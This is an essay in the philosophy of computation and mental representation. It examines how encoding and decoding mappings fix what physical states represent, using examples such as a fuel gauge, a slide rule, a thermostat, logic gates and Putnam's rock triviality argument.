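# Encoding, decoding and what a physical system represents

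## How encoding, decoding and implementation bear on representation

A representation is a state of one thing that stands for something else. The height of the mercury in a thermometer stands for the temperature of the room, and many neuroscientists hold that the firing of certain brain cells stands for the edges or faces that an animal sees. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, such as a voltage or a pattern of firing. The content is what the vehicle represents, or how it represents things as being. A state with content is accurate only if the world is a certain way, and the philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, calls this requirement a satisfaction condition.

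An instrument can measure a representation's vehicle, but the content is more puzzling, because a reading of 3 volts on its own has nothing to do with petrol, faces or the number seven. What gives a physical state its content?

One answer starts from how engineers and neuroscientists already describe systems that handle information. They describe an encoding, which maps things in the world to internal states, and a decoding, which maps those states to an estimate, an answer or an act. On this proposal, if a system really carries out such a pair of mappings, the pair settles what its states represent. Versions of the proposal come from the philosophy of computation, theoretical neuroscience and the theory of content, and they differ on what "really carries out" should mean.

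### The scheme

Let X be the domain to represent: amounts of petrol, say, or pairs of numbers. An encoding function e takes each x in X to an internal state e(x), which belongs to a set of states S. A physical process f turns that state into another state in S. A decoding function d takes the result to a value in Y, where Y may be X over again or a set of answers or acts. Finally there is F, the abstract function from X to Y that someone claims the system carries out, such as addition. The system implements F when

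d(f(e(x))) = F(x), for every x in X.

The agreement condition requires that applying F to x on paper gives the same value in Y as putting x into the machine, letting the physics run and reading off the result. The content of a state is then the value that the decoding map d assigns to it.

Robert Cummins's chapter *Interpretational Semantics* (1989) contains an early version, worked out for an adding machine. The machine physically satisfies a function g from button presses to displays, and an interpretation I takes presses and displays to numbers. The machine adds if g(x) = y exactly when +(I(x)) = I(y). The same interpretation decodes when applied to the display and encodes when run backwards from numbers to buttons. Cummins then claims that this is all there is to the machine's representing numbers. He thinks it more important that the machine represents numbers because it adds, though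 people tend to explain its adding by saying that it represents numbers.

*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) uses a similar diagram for a different purpose, to distinguish computers from other physical objects. A user encodes an abstract problem in a device, the device evolves by its own physics, and the user decodes the final state. The decoded result need only match the abstract calculation within a margin ε, whose size depends on the use. An undergraduate measuring a well-studied device for an assignment can accept a larger margin than a team searching for the Higgs boson. The paper treats encoding and decoding separately because decoding need not be the reverse of encoding. In one kind of computing with nuclear magnetic resonance, for example, the operator encodes the input bits as phases and time delays of radio pulses, and decodes the output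 bit from the intensity of a spectrum.

### A fuel gauge

Fred Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, uses a fuel gauge as one example of a representing device. Suppose a car's tank holds 60 litres. A float moves a sensor, which outputs V = 0.1 L volts when the tank contains L litres. A wire carries this voltage to the dashboard, where the needle points to the number 10 V. With 30 litres in the tank, the sensor outputs 3 volts and the dial shows 30. In general, d(f(e(L))) = 10 × 0.1 × L = L, so the gauge implements the identity function on litres. If the wire loses 0.05 volts, the dial reads half a litre too low, but the gauge still meets the agreement condition with a margin of one litre. A different decoding gives different contents. If a warning lamp lights below 0.6 volts, its lit state has the content "fewer than 6 litres".

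Now the float sticks at the 30-litre mark and the driver burns 18 litres. The tank holds 12 litres, so the sensor should deliver 1.2 volts, but it still delivers 3. Since d(3) = 30, the state represents the tank as holding 30 litres, 18 more than it does. This is misrepresentation because the state has a content that doesn't match the world.

Covariation alone would not give this result. Suppose a state represents whatever it regularly goes along with. While the float moved freely, 3 volts went along with 30 litres. Since the float stuck, 3 volts has also gone along with 20 litres and with 12. If we count all of these occasions, the state represents something like "30 litres, or less with a stuck float", which is true of the tank. If we count only the occasions since the float stuck, the voltage no longer varies with the fuel, so the state represents nothing about it. Either way, the state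 is not in error. Egan describes the same problem for theories that explain content in terms of causes. If cats usually cause a state, but a large rat causes it on a dark night, these theories need a further condition for the state to count as a mistake.

The decoding is another such condition. It assigns 30 litres to 3 volts whatever produced the voltage, but it doesn't specify which tank the reading is about. Dretske distinguishes what a device represents (this tank) from how the device represents it (as half full), and compares the two to topic and comment. The decoding determines the comment, while the topic depends on which tank the sensor's float sits in. If the float had stuck in a neighbour's tank that really held 30 litres, the same 3 volts would have been accurate.

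The scheme also has an internal difficulty with false content. With the float stuck, d(f(e(12))) is 30 and the agreement condition fails. If states had content only while the system met the condition, a broken gauge's states would have no content and so could not be false. The mappings therefore have to come from the gauge as it normally works, and the state has to keep its content through the breakdown. Cummins's definition similarly requires that button presses for n and m "normally" lead to a display for their sum. This leaves unexplained what makes the working years normal and the stuck week abnormal.

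What justifies the decoding d(V) = 10 V? Suppose a rival decoding, d*, agrees with d everywhere except that it maps 3 volts to 12 litres. Under d*, today's state comes out true. Nobody would take d* seriously, but mathematics does not rule it out, since "mappings are cheap", as Egan remarks in *How to think about mental content*.

The figures on the dial don't determine what the gauge represents, because a factory can fit the wrong dial. Cummins makes the point with an adding machine whose buttons carry the wrong labels. Calling them wrong makes sense only if the machine's states have a meaning in the system that does not depend on the labels. Dretske thinks that the construction of the gauge and the laws that govern its operation clearly reveal what it indicates, and about what. That is plausible for a gauge, though the construction includes the float that sticks, and the laws of physics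 hold for stuck floats too. Egan thinks that a content assignment needs a real fit between mechanism and world, and that whoever is explaining the system then chooses among the fits to suit their purposes. Egan adds in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.

According to *When does a control system compute?* (2026), which restates the Horsman scheme, when the two routes disagree, scientists correct the abstract model, while people who use a device to compute debug the device, including how they feed in its input and represent its output. A mechanic faced with a wrong reading can likewise free the float or change the dial. The disagreement alone does not show which of them is at fault, so anyone who calls the voltage false is already treating the decoding as fixed.

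### Two things called encoding

The word "encoding" is used for both a causal process and an assignment, and the two are easy to confuse. In a fuel gauge, petrol lifts a float and the float sets a voltage. When light from a face reaches an eye, cells fire. These processes happen whether or not anyone interprets them, but an interpreter has to choose an assignment. For example, the designers of ordinary computers chose to let high voltage stand for 1 and low voltage for 0, and they could have chosen the reverse.

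When the domain consists of numbers, the domain cannot cause the encoding, because numbers cannot cause anything. Horsman and colleagues call it a category error to suppose that abstract and physical things can act on each other. Someone has to prepare a physical state that counts as the number. Physics limits the choice of state, because the designer must know how the device behaves, and convenience limits it further. A user of Charles Babbage's mechanical calculating engine could set a dial to an angle marked "2", whereas programmers who had to punch the right holes in a card found the work tedious and made many mistakes.

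In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) says that X encodes Y if some mathematical function takes inputs from Y and converts them into outputs in X. This definition is wide enough for both senses. He applies it to brain cells, where the interesting claim is causal. But the existence of a function does not show that anything in the world produces the outputs from the inputs.

In the fuel gauge, the two senses agree as long as the float moves. Thirty litres cause 3 volts, and the interpreter assigns 30 litres to 3 volts. Once the float sticks, 12 litres can produce 3 volts, but the interpreter still assigns 30 litres to that voltage. The error is this mismatch between the causal process and the assignment. An account that includes only the causal process has no mismatch and therefore no error, while one that includes only the assignment makes the error depend on whoever made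 the assignment.

Decoders can be divided into two kinds in much the same way. An experimenter's decoder is a function that a researcher fits to recorded brain activity. Later parts of the same brain may also decode that activity, affecting what the animal does, and this is called the system's own decoder. Heemskerk stresses that the two can differ, because a researcher with good instruments may extract information that the rest of the brain cannot.

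### Four tests

Four tests help to judge any claim that a pair of mappings gives a state its content. The first two, which Egan presents as widely accepted constraints, are that the account must allow for error and that the content must be determinate. The other two are that not everything should count as a representation and that content should help to explain behaviour. These come from William Ramsey's 2007 list of conditions on a theory of mental representation, which Egan sets out and partly rejects.

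Room for error means that a state can represent the world as being a way it isn't. The gauge meets this condition if d is the right decoding, but not if the interpreter may revise the decoding after each look into the tank, as with d*, because then no reading is ever false.

The gauge does less well on determinacy. Suppose the tank is a box in which each centimetre of depth holds 2 litres, so that 3 volts corresponds both to 30 litres and to a float 15 centimetres above the floor. A decoding into centimetres, d(V) = 5 V, meets the agreement condition for heights just as the first one does for litres. Now suppose the car is parked on a slope with 20 litres in the tank, so that the fuel collects at the float's end and lifts it to 15 centimetres. "The float is at 15 centimetres" is true and "there are 30 litres" is false, and the agreement condition does not determine which of them the state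 represents. This indeterminacy also undermines the first test because, as Egan points out, no one can identify when a state misrepresents without a definite condition of accuracy. One can appeal to the driver, who cares about litres, but then what the state represents depends partly on the driver's interests. Accounts of content based on causes, evolved functions or structural likeness have their own troubles with determinacy.

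The third test guards against accounts so broad that even pebbles and door keys count as representing something. Accounts based on mappings risk failing it, since critics charge that freely chosen mappings would let any object represent anything. The test works best on clear cases, because people disagree about borderline ones. Egan reports a long dispute over the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that rise as a steam engine speeds up and so close its steam valve. William Bechtel and Anthony Chemero hold that the angle of the arms represents the speed, while Ramsey and Lawrence Shapiro deny it. Egan sees no threat to her own account, because it describes how cognitive neuroscience uses the notion of representation and isn't a general theory of what representation is.

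The last test is the most contested of the four. For a state's content to matter, the state must help to control behaviour through the properties that make it a representation. Dretske illustrates this with a picture of a black horse that someone uses to cover a hole in a wall. The picture has content, but a picture of a white cow would have covered the hole equally well.

Suppose the car has a controller that saves fuel by switching off the heater when the voltage falls below 1.5. With the float stuck at 3 volts and 12 litres in the tank, the heater stays on. The voltage explains this completely, because 3 is more than 1.5. The content seems to add an explanation of why 1.5 was a sensible threshold and why the rule has now failed. Egan would answer that facts about how the voltage normally covaries with the fuel already belong to the theory, and that talk of content is a gloss that helps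 people follow it. She rejects the demand that content explain what a state does because she thinks it reverses the order of explanation, since theorists choose a content to bring out a state's causal role. Heemskerk argues instead that where later parts of a system can decode a content, a change in that content changes what the system does or how it does it.

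## Beakers, slide rules and adding machines: content in devices built to compute

A beaker with a scale on its side can add. To add 2 and 3, someone puts 2 litres of water in one jug and 3 in another, pours both into the beaker and reads 5 on the scale. The encoding maps a number n to n litres of water, the physical process is the pouring, and the decoding maps the height of the water back to a number. The agreement condition holds, apart from a small error due to the drops left in the jugs.

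Suppose the second jug holds ethanol. Water and ethanol pack together more closely when mixed, so at room temperature equal volumes come to about 3.6 per cent less than their sum. Two litres of each make about 3.86 litres. A user who rounds to the nearest whole number still gets 4, so the beaker still adds within that margin. But 10 litres of each make about 19.3 litres, which rounds to 19. Whether the beaker adds therefore depends on the numbers being added as well as on the margin. Errors can also build up when one result is used in the next sum. Horsman and colleagues note this complication for any device that meets the agreement condition only approximately.

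A slide rule consists of two rulers that slide along each other. Each number x is marked at a distance from the left-hand end proportional to its logarithm, which is the power to which 10 must be raised to give x. The logarithm of 2 is 0.301 and that of 3 is 0.477, so on a rule one metre long the mark for 2 is at 30.1 centimetres and the mark for 3 at 47.7. To multiply 2 by 3, the user lays one length after the other and reads the mark at 77.8 centimetres, which is 6, because 0.778 is the logarithm of 6.

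Two plain rulers with evenly spaced marks would have added instead. The physical process is the same, putting lengths end to end, but the encoding and decoding differ. A length of 30.1 centimetres stands for 2 on the slide rule and for 30.1 on the plain ruler. Changing only the decoding can also change the function. If the user encodes 2 and 3 on the slide rule's scale but measures the total in metres, the answer is 0.778, and the device computes the logarithm of the product.

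The encoding also affects what counts as a small error. A user who misplaces the slider by a millimetre on this rule gets an answer about 0.23 per cent out, whether the answer is 2 or 9. On plain rulers, the same slip always shifts the answer by a tenth of a centimetre. So the agreement condition needs both a margin and a measure of error that suits the function.

### Cummins on simulation

In the terms of Cummins's *Interpretational Semantics*, both pairs of rulers satisfy the same physical function, which maps two lengths to their total length. But because the pairs are interpreted differently, one instantiates the abstract function of multiplication and the other instantiates addition.

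Cummins says that the physical function simulates the abstract one, and he calls the resulting representation s-representation, with "s" for simulation. He thinks it also covers scientific diagrams. Galileo drew a rectangle whose area stood for the distance covered by a body at constant speed, and a triangle whose area stood for the distance covered by an accelerating one. The areas represent the distances because the geometry matches the motion, and Galileo's intention alone would not have made them do so. Similarly, a programmer may intend part of a bridge-playing program to represent an opponent's cards, but it doesn't represent them if the program fails badly. Fixing a different part of the program could make it do so.

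Simulation comes in degrees, so on this view misrepresenting and failing to represent also differ only in degree. That fits the ethanol beaker, which gets all its sums slightly wrong. It fits the stuck fuel gauge less well, since one particular reading was false and the mapping as a whole was fine. Error also depends on the target function. For equal volumes of water and ethanol, the beaker simulates addition poorly but simulates "add, then take off 3.6 per cent" very well. Cummins accepts this, and thinks the existence of other functions does no harm to an explanation that uses addition. But their existence does mean that the facts about the beaker don't by themselves pick out one content.

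Cummins wants to exclude some interpretations. If any one-to-one mapping would do, every adding machine would also multiply. Someone who enters 2 and 2 and sees 4 can correctly read it as the product. If they then enter 1 and 3, they see 4 again, but the product is 3. To keep interpreting the machine as multiplying, they have to work out the product themselves and ignore the display. Cummins calls this cheating. He requires a "direct" interpretation, in which the machine does the work and the interpreter does very little, but he admits that he can't define directness. He doesn't want to rule out every interpretation that takes effort, because a machine that adds in base 3 still adds, even if its user finds the results hard to read.

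The slide rule shows why a definition would be hard to write. Without the printed scales, a user would have to calculate logarithms, which takes more effort than multiplying 2 by 3. But the user never multiplies anything and gets the answer from the wooden rule. The printed scale works like a lookup table calculated long ago. Cummins worries about such tables because a user can read answers from one without repeating the calculation behind it. The slide rule clearly multiplies if the printed scale counts as part of the device, but if the scale is part of the interpretation, the device only joins lengths, and much of the credit goes to whoever printed the scale.

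### Egan's two functions

Egan divides the interpretation of an adder into two mappings. A realization function maps physical states to symbols, and an interpretation function maps symbols to numbers. In a binary adder, the realization function might map a high voltage to the symbol 1 and a low voltage to 0. The interpretation function then maps the string 11 to the number three. For the beaker, rounding serves as a realization function because it maps every water level from 4.5 to 5.5 litres to the same symbol, "5".

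The two mappings can go wrong separately. A technician who crosses the wires to the display disrupts the first. A user who reads binary numerals as decimal gets the second wrong, and may not notice at once. When the adder turns 01 and 10 into 11, the user reads that one plus ten is eleven, which is true. But when it turns 01 and 01 into 10, the user reads that one plus one is ten. The agreement condition has to cover every input because a single correct result fits many interpretations.

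Egan calls the content of such states mathematical content, and it is the same whether the adder counts votes or litres of petrol. She includes the mathematical function in the scientific theory of a mechanism, so her claim that content is only a gloss applies to content about its surroundings.

### The compute cycle

Horsman and colleagues describe what a person does with a device like this. In one of their examples, six friends use a calculator to split a restaurant bill of £50. In the terms of the 2026 paper *When does a control system compute?*, the cycle has five steps.

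1. Encode: the friends put their problem in a form that the calculator can handle, 50 ÷ 6.
2. Instantiate: they press the keys, which sets voltages in the circuit.
3. Evolve: the circuit changes those voltages according to its own physics.
4. Represent: they read the final state as a string of digits, 8.3333333.
5. Decode: they take the digits as the answer to their problem, £8.33 each.

The first two steps make up the general scheme's encoding function, and the last two make up its decoding function. Egan's realization function belongs to the fourth step and her interpretation function to the fifth.

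The friends don't know the answer in advance. An engineer testing the calculator also works out 50 ÷ 6 on paper and compares the results. A user relies on earlier tests instead, and Horsman and colleagues think this reliance makes the activity computing. They define physical computing as using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) adds that a device is a computer for a specific domain of inputs and operations. A beaker of water and ethanol might then be a computer for small sums but not for large ones. The first person to mix the two liquids to see whether their volumes added up was doing an experiment rather than computing.

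Confidence in a device can be misplaced. People often describe a soap film as computing the shortest network that joins a set of points. This description assumes that the film settles into the state with the least energy, which Horsman and colleagues point out doesn't always happen. A film can get stuck in a shape that small movements won't improve, even though a shorter network exists. The fault then lies with the simple physical model that led people to trust the film's answer, not with the film.

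### A calculator in an empty room

The cycle needs something to do the encoding and decoding. Horsman and colleagues call this the computational entity, and later papers call it the representational entity. It only has to be capable of the encoding and decoding in question, and doesn't have to be human, conscious or alive, or intend to compute. Horsman and colleagues treat whether it has this capability as a matter of fact. Someone watching a student with a calculator can find out whether the student is entering problems and reading off answers. If a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation, the cat isn't computing, because it can't do that encoding.

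A person can also be part of a computer without being the representational entity. Before electronic machines, organisations employed groups of people, called computers, who each carried out small, repetitive steps of a large calculation. They had no access to the encoding or decoding, so on this account they were part of the device, and whoever set the problem was its user.

Suppose the student keys in 50 ÷ 6 and leaves the room before the answer appears. The circuit goes through the same changes as it would have if the student had stayed. Horsman and colleagues hold that without a decoding step, the circuit isn't computing. They compare it to an Egyptian inscription, which communicated nothing during the centuries when nobody could read hieroglyphs, though it had the potential to.

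Under this rule, whether the circuit computed at noon depends on whether the student comes back at one o'clock and reads the display, because reading it counts as decoding. Horsman and colleagues are asking when a system computes, not what gives its states content. But if the same rule applied to content, a wrong answer that nobody read would have no content, and so it wouldn't be wrong. The rule could require only that a decoding be possible, but then the inscription would have passed even while it was undeciphered, since scholars did eventually decipher it.

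### When no user reads the result

Many devices work without anyone reading their results. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a coil of two bonded metals bends as the temperature changes, because one metal expands more than the other. When the room cools to the set temperature, the end of the coil touches a contact and the heater comes on. *When does a control system compute?* treats the coil as a computer. The position of its end encodes the room's temperature, the contact encodes the desired temperature, and the difference between them produces an on or off signal.

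The representational entity here is the heater, or in general whatever the controller controls. The thermostat's cycle therefore ends with a physical change, a warmer room, whereas a calculator's ends with an abstract answer. The thermostat's cycle also repeats, and because the room goes on warming or cooling while the coil moves, each signal is slightly out of date and the agreement is only approximate. The paper concludes that every control system contains computing, though most control systems as a whole are not computers.

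A driver turning the heater knob in an old car takes the place of the coil. The paper classes the driver as the computer in the system. If the driver adjusts the heat to suit a passenger, the passenger is the representational entity.

The paper treats the steam-engine governor the same way. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder had argued that the governor's arms do not represent the engine's speed, since correlation alone isn't representation, and he proposed asking whether talk of representation helps to explain the device. The paper replies that it does, because it explains why engineers designed the linkage so that the height of a collar would stand for the speed. But the paper also holds that a purely physical description is enough to understand how the governor works. That concession weakens the reply, because the representational description mostly explains the engineers' choices rather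 than how the governor works.

On this account a thermostat computes in an empty house, because the heater responds to its signal. The calculator in the empty room controls nothing, so it still doesn't compute, although it would if someone connected its output to a machine. The heater's role raises a difficulty, however, because the paper treats the heater as only a proxy for the engineer who designed the system. If the engineer is essential, then a past act of design supplies the mappings and the heater adds little. If the heater is enough without an engineer, the account needs a reason why a pond that responds to the streams feeding it isn't a representational entity as well. The paper does cite earlier work in which a bacterium is its own representational entity, so its framework doesn't always require an engineer.

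### What people stipulate

Wiggershaus, in *Implementation-as*, gives the central role to agreements among people. His account builds on theories of how pictures and scientific models represent. One of his examples is the MONIAC, a machine about two metres tall that pumps coloured water through tanks and tubes to model a national economy. The water stands for money, and a litre might stand for a million pounds. People can also use the machine as an analogue computer to solve a set of differential equations.

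Wiggershaus sets four conditions for a device to implement a program or other formal computation. People must specify which computation the device is supposed to carry out. They must choose which of its physical features count as computational states and keep that choice fixed. They need an encoding that relates those states to the states of the formal computation. Finally, they must ascribe at least one of the encoded states to that computation.

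The second condition also requires the device's chosen features to respond reliably, so that a different input would have led to a suitably different output. Wiggershaus adds this requirement to answer the charge of triviality that Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised against accounts of computing.

Wiggershaus describes two main types of encoding. A digital encoding uses numerals in a base, as in the binary adder. An analogue encoding uses the size of a physical quantity, as in the beaker, and he defines it by a linear relation between the quantity and what it stands for. A slide rule doesn't fit that definition, because equal lengths along it multiply the number instead of adding to it. He leaves open whether there are further types, but the slide rule suggests the analogue definition should at least be wider.

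The first condition provides a standard for identifying errors. Wiggershaus quotes Saul Kripke's remark that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on the program its designer intended, and cannot be determined from the machine as a physical object alone. The same output may be correct for one program and an error for another.

On one reading of the four conditions, the calculator in the empty room computes, because its makers and users settled long ago what its states stand for and the conditions don't require them to be present. But Wiggershaus also sums up his view by saying that computation occurs when people use physical systems as tools for working out a function, and nobody is using the calculator. The first reading seems better, since people do leave programs running overnight. On either reading, a calculator that came together by accident, and that nobody had ever adopted, would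 not compute, however well its circuits matched division. For Cummins, though, its states would represent numbers as long as a suitable interpretation exists, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

The two also differ about devices whose makers have disappeared. Cummins imagines an archaeologist who digs up an adding machine and discovers what its states represent by finding an interpretation under which it adds. Wiggershaus is more doubtful that anyone could be certain an interpretation is the right one. He cites the Antikythera mechanism, a hand-powered Greek device recovered from a shipwreck, whose purpose still puzzles scholars. He thinks observation and testing can reveal a great deal about such a machine without settling which function its makers intended.

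### Design and function

Another proposal is that the mappings depend on what the device is for. Cummins describes this approach as starting with all the interpretations that fit and selecting the one that matches the function of the process. He attributes versions of it to Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan. The proposal easily accommodates the calculator in the empty room, because the calculator's function is to divide whether or not anyone is watching, and 8.3333333 is the correct result.

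The word "design" can mean a device's detailed plan or the purpose behind that plan. A fault in Intel's Pentium processor, which made the chip give wrong answers to some divisions, shows the difference. Horsman and colleagues describe the cause as a software error that became part of the hardware design. The chips followed the detailed plan, so they made no mistake by that standard. To say that they divided wrongly, we have to appeal to the plan's purpose, which was division.

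Cummins thinks that appealing to function doesn't narrow down the content. Suppose a shop's till uses an adding machine to total the bill, and opens its drawer when the payment is at least as large as the total. The total now has a clear function, but someone could read every numeral in the system as twice its usual value. The adding machine would still add, because 2x + 2y = 2(x + y), and the drawer would still open at the right moment. The causes of the till's behaviour, and any history of selection for tills that work, depend on its physical states, which are the same under both readings.

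A defender of design can correctly answer that the makers meant the numerals to have their usual values, but this answer relies on what some people stipulated, just as Wiggershaus's account does. For manufactured devices, then, the dispute between use and design is largely about when someone has to supply the mappings, though it would be deeper for systems that nobody made.

Part of the disagreement may also come from treating separate questions as one. Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, distinguishes three questions: how a formal structure relates to a physical system, which computation the system performs, and what separates computing systems from everything else. Williams argues that theories that don't appeal to meaning mostly answer the first question, while theories that do appeal to it answer the second, so the two kinds can be combined. The calculator's circuit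 still has the structure that division requires when the room is empty, but the till example shows that structure alone doesn't determine what the display stands for.

Some computers do settle part of that question through their own operation. The IAS machine, which a team in Princeton finished in 1952, kept numbers and instructions in the same memory, in strings of 40 binary digits. Wiggershaus gives this string as an example:

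0000000100011111010000000101000111110101

When the control unit receives the string as an instruction, the machine loads the number stored at address 500 and adds the number stored at address 501. If the arithmetic unit received the same string as data, it would treat the string as a number, which would be 4,819,276,277 if read as an ordinary binary whole number. The part of the machine that receives the string determines whether it works as an instruction or a number, and no person needs to be present. But the machine's operation doesn't determine whether the number stored at address 500 is an amount of money or a volume of petrol.

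## The rock and the logic gate: can any object be made to represent anything?

The agreement condition leaves the choice of mappings open. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used that freedom in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) to argue that an ordinary rock carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. The triviality objection is that if he is right, and if carrying out a pair of mappings is enough for content, then a rock represents whatever anyone likes.

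The computations in question are those of finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is a list of states with a rule that gives the next state for each. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, each leading to the other, so over seven steps it runs ABABABA. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains Putnam's argument that a rock goes through the same sequence between 12:00 and 12:07.

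1. Divide the seven minutes into stretches of one minute. Let s1 be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. A total state is the rock's complete physical make-up at an instant.
2. Observe that no total state belongs to two of these sets. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
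3. Say that the rock is in state a whenever its total state belongs to s1, s3, s5 or s7.
4. Say that it is in state b whenever its total state belongs to s2, s4 or s6.
5. Map a to A and b to B.

The rock goes through the sequence abababa, which the mapping turns into ABABABA. The agreement condition holds at every step. For example, decoding the rock at 12:02 gives A, the rule on paper turns A into B, and decoding the rock a minute later gives B. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, because the interpreter can put each set of total states into the group that matches the automaton's next state. The interpreter can also let A mean that a tank is full and B that it is empty.

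John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, an early word processor, because "some pattern of molecule movements" in it has the same structure as the program (quoted in Rescorla, *A Theory of Computational Implementation*). Searle's claim is broader than Putnam's, since it covers every computation and every object, but he argues for it in much less detail.

### One gate, two functions

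Nobody believes that the rock computes anything, so we naturally expect to find a fault in the mapping. We don't have that reason to expect a fault with a logic gate. One such gate has two input wires and one output wire, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The table gives its behaviour in volts, and then under two ways of reading the voltages as digits.

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
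|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the truth table for AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The fourth is the truth table for OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings meet the agreement condition exactly for every input, and each uses one convention for all three wires. If the interpreter uses different conventions for the inputs and the output, the gate computes still other functions. For example, if high means 1 for the inputs and 0 for the output, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1.

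The gate can be read as computing only a few functions, while the rock can be read as computing anything. One of the four rows in the gate's table has a different output from the other three, and no relabelling of the wires changes that. So nobody can read the gate as computing "exclusive or", which gives 1 in two rows and 0 in the other two. But the gate's readings are much harder to dismiss than the rock's. The two groups of voltages aren't arbitrary, the table covers every possible input, and anyone can learn either reading in a few seconds. A remedy may therefore rule out the rock's readings without ruling out the gate's.

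### States that never occurred

Chalmers accepts that the rock goes through the sequence abababa but denies that it therefore implements the automaton. He argues that to implement the rule that A leads to B, a system must go from a to b however it got into a, and that the rock fails this requirement in two ways.

One failure concerns the steps the rock did take. Its surroundings constantly affect it, so if a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a total state belonging to neither group. Putnam tried to prove that each state determines the next, but his proof uses information about the rock's surroundings during the following minute, which Chalmers considers illegitimate. The next state unsurprisingly follows if that information is fixed in advance.

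Putnam's recipe also fails to account for steps that the rock never took. Suppose the automaton has a third state, C, which leads to A. The run ABABABA never visits C, so the recipe gives C no physical counterpart and doesn't determine what the rock would do in that state. The rock therefore matches only one trace of the automaton, meaning the sequence of states in a single run, rather than the automaton's whole structure.

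Chalmers then shows how to repair Putnam's argument. He supposes that the rock contains a clock (a part that goes reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it) and a dial (a part that stays in whichever position someone puts it). Marks on the surface could serve as the dial. The notation [2,1] means that the clock is at its second tick and the dial is at position 1. The actual run uses dial position 1, so the interpreter maps [1,1] to A, [2,1] to B, [3,1] to A and so on. This run never reaches C, so the interpreter uses dial position 2 for a run that starts there, mapping [1,2] to C, [2,2] to A and [3,2] to B. Under this mapping, if the rock had started in C, it would have gone on to A. The method extends to any number of unused states, and Chalmers concludes that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

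So requiring the right behaviour in unrealised cases does not rule out even rocks. According to Rescorla, Chalmers concludes that triviality arguments succeed for simple automata, whose states have no parts, but fail for computations whose states have parts, such as those of a digital circuit. For these computations, the mapping must assign each element of the computation to a separate component of the physical system. To implement a circuit with three memory cells, a rock would need three separate pieces that respond to one another in the right way. Grouping the rock's total states does not supply such pieces.

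Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues only that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a finite stretch of time. Bishop is concerned with states of mind, where it may seem odd that something that never happened could make a difference. But what would have happened does matter to content, as the fuel gauge shows. Suppose the float sticks at 30 litres during a week when the tank holds 30 litres. The week's record of voltages is the same as a working gauge would have produced. To say that the gauge wasn't measuring the fuel, we have to appeal to what the voltage would have been with 20 litres in the tank. Using only traces, we could not distinguish the stuck gauge from a working one, or a correct reading from a lucky one.

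These requirements don't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. Under both readings, it would respond correctly to all four pairs of inputs, whether or not anyone ever supplies them. Each digit also has its own wire, so both readings meet the demand for separate components.

### How much work the mapping does

Another suspicion is that the mapping does all the computing in the rock example. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* illustrates this with a list of whole numbers. If we pair the first step of a program with 1, the second with 2, and so on, then by Putnam's reasoning the numbers "implement" the program, even though the mapping is just a list of the program's steps.

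The point is easier to see with the wall than with ABABABA, where sorting odd from even takes hardly any work. To say which movement of molecules corresponds to the letter q appearing on a screen, someone would have to run the word processor on a real computer and copy its states, one by one, into a table beside the states of the wall. If the typist pressed one more key, the table would need another entry, and examining the wall would not help anyone find it. A limit on complexity would give some content to Cummins's demand for a "direct" interpretation by requiring that using the system together with its mapping take less work than doing the computation without the system. The forum post denies that every mapping fails in this way, and appeals to reductions, which in computational complexity theory are ways of translating one problem into another.

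Such a limit would rule out the wall and long runs of the rock. A rock with a steady clock would still count as an implementation of ABABABA. That may be the right result, because such a rock could help someone keep track of odd and even minutes.

The limit doesn't favor either reading of the gate, because "high means 1" and "high means 0" are equally short. An engineer who wants OR from an AND gate has to add three inverters, one on each wire, and getting AND from an OR gate also takes three. The OR reading seems to add work only if we start from the AND reading.

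### Groups and labels

According to Rescorla, Jack Copeland, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Matthias Scheutz would let a mapping use only "natural" physical states, which would exclude a state defined as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7. Chalmers didn't pursue this restriction in 1996, because he saw no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states, though he later saw some merit in it.

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account offers a way to tell which objects compute. He defines a computing system as a mechanism whose parts process certain states according to rules. The parts count as computational because of what they do in the mechanism, whatever an observer calls them. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, report that for Piccinini it is arbitrary which digit is called "0" and which "1", but which physical states count as the same digit depends on how the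 mechanism treats them.

This gives a good reason to reject the rock as an example of representation. No part of the rock responds one way to the states in s1 and s3 and another way to those in s2 and s4, so the grouping exists only in the interpreter's table. The gate itself sorts voltages into high and low, because 4.8 volts and 5.1 volts on an input wire have the same effect on the output, while 0.2 volts has a different one.

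Sometimes a single component does not settle even how its physical states should be grouped. Consider a gate with three levels, low, middle and high, whose output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes AND if middle and low both count as 0, but OR if middle and high both count as 1. High means 1 in both cases, so the difference is in the grouping rather than the names. The gate by itself distinguishes all three levels. A lamp driven by its output groups middle with high if it lights at both levels, or middle with low if it lights only at high. A mechanist can therefore settle the grouping by looking at what the rest of the system does with the output.

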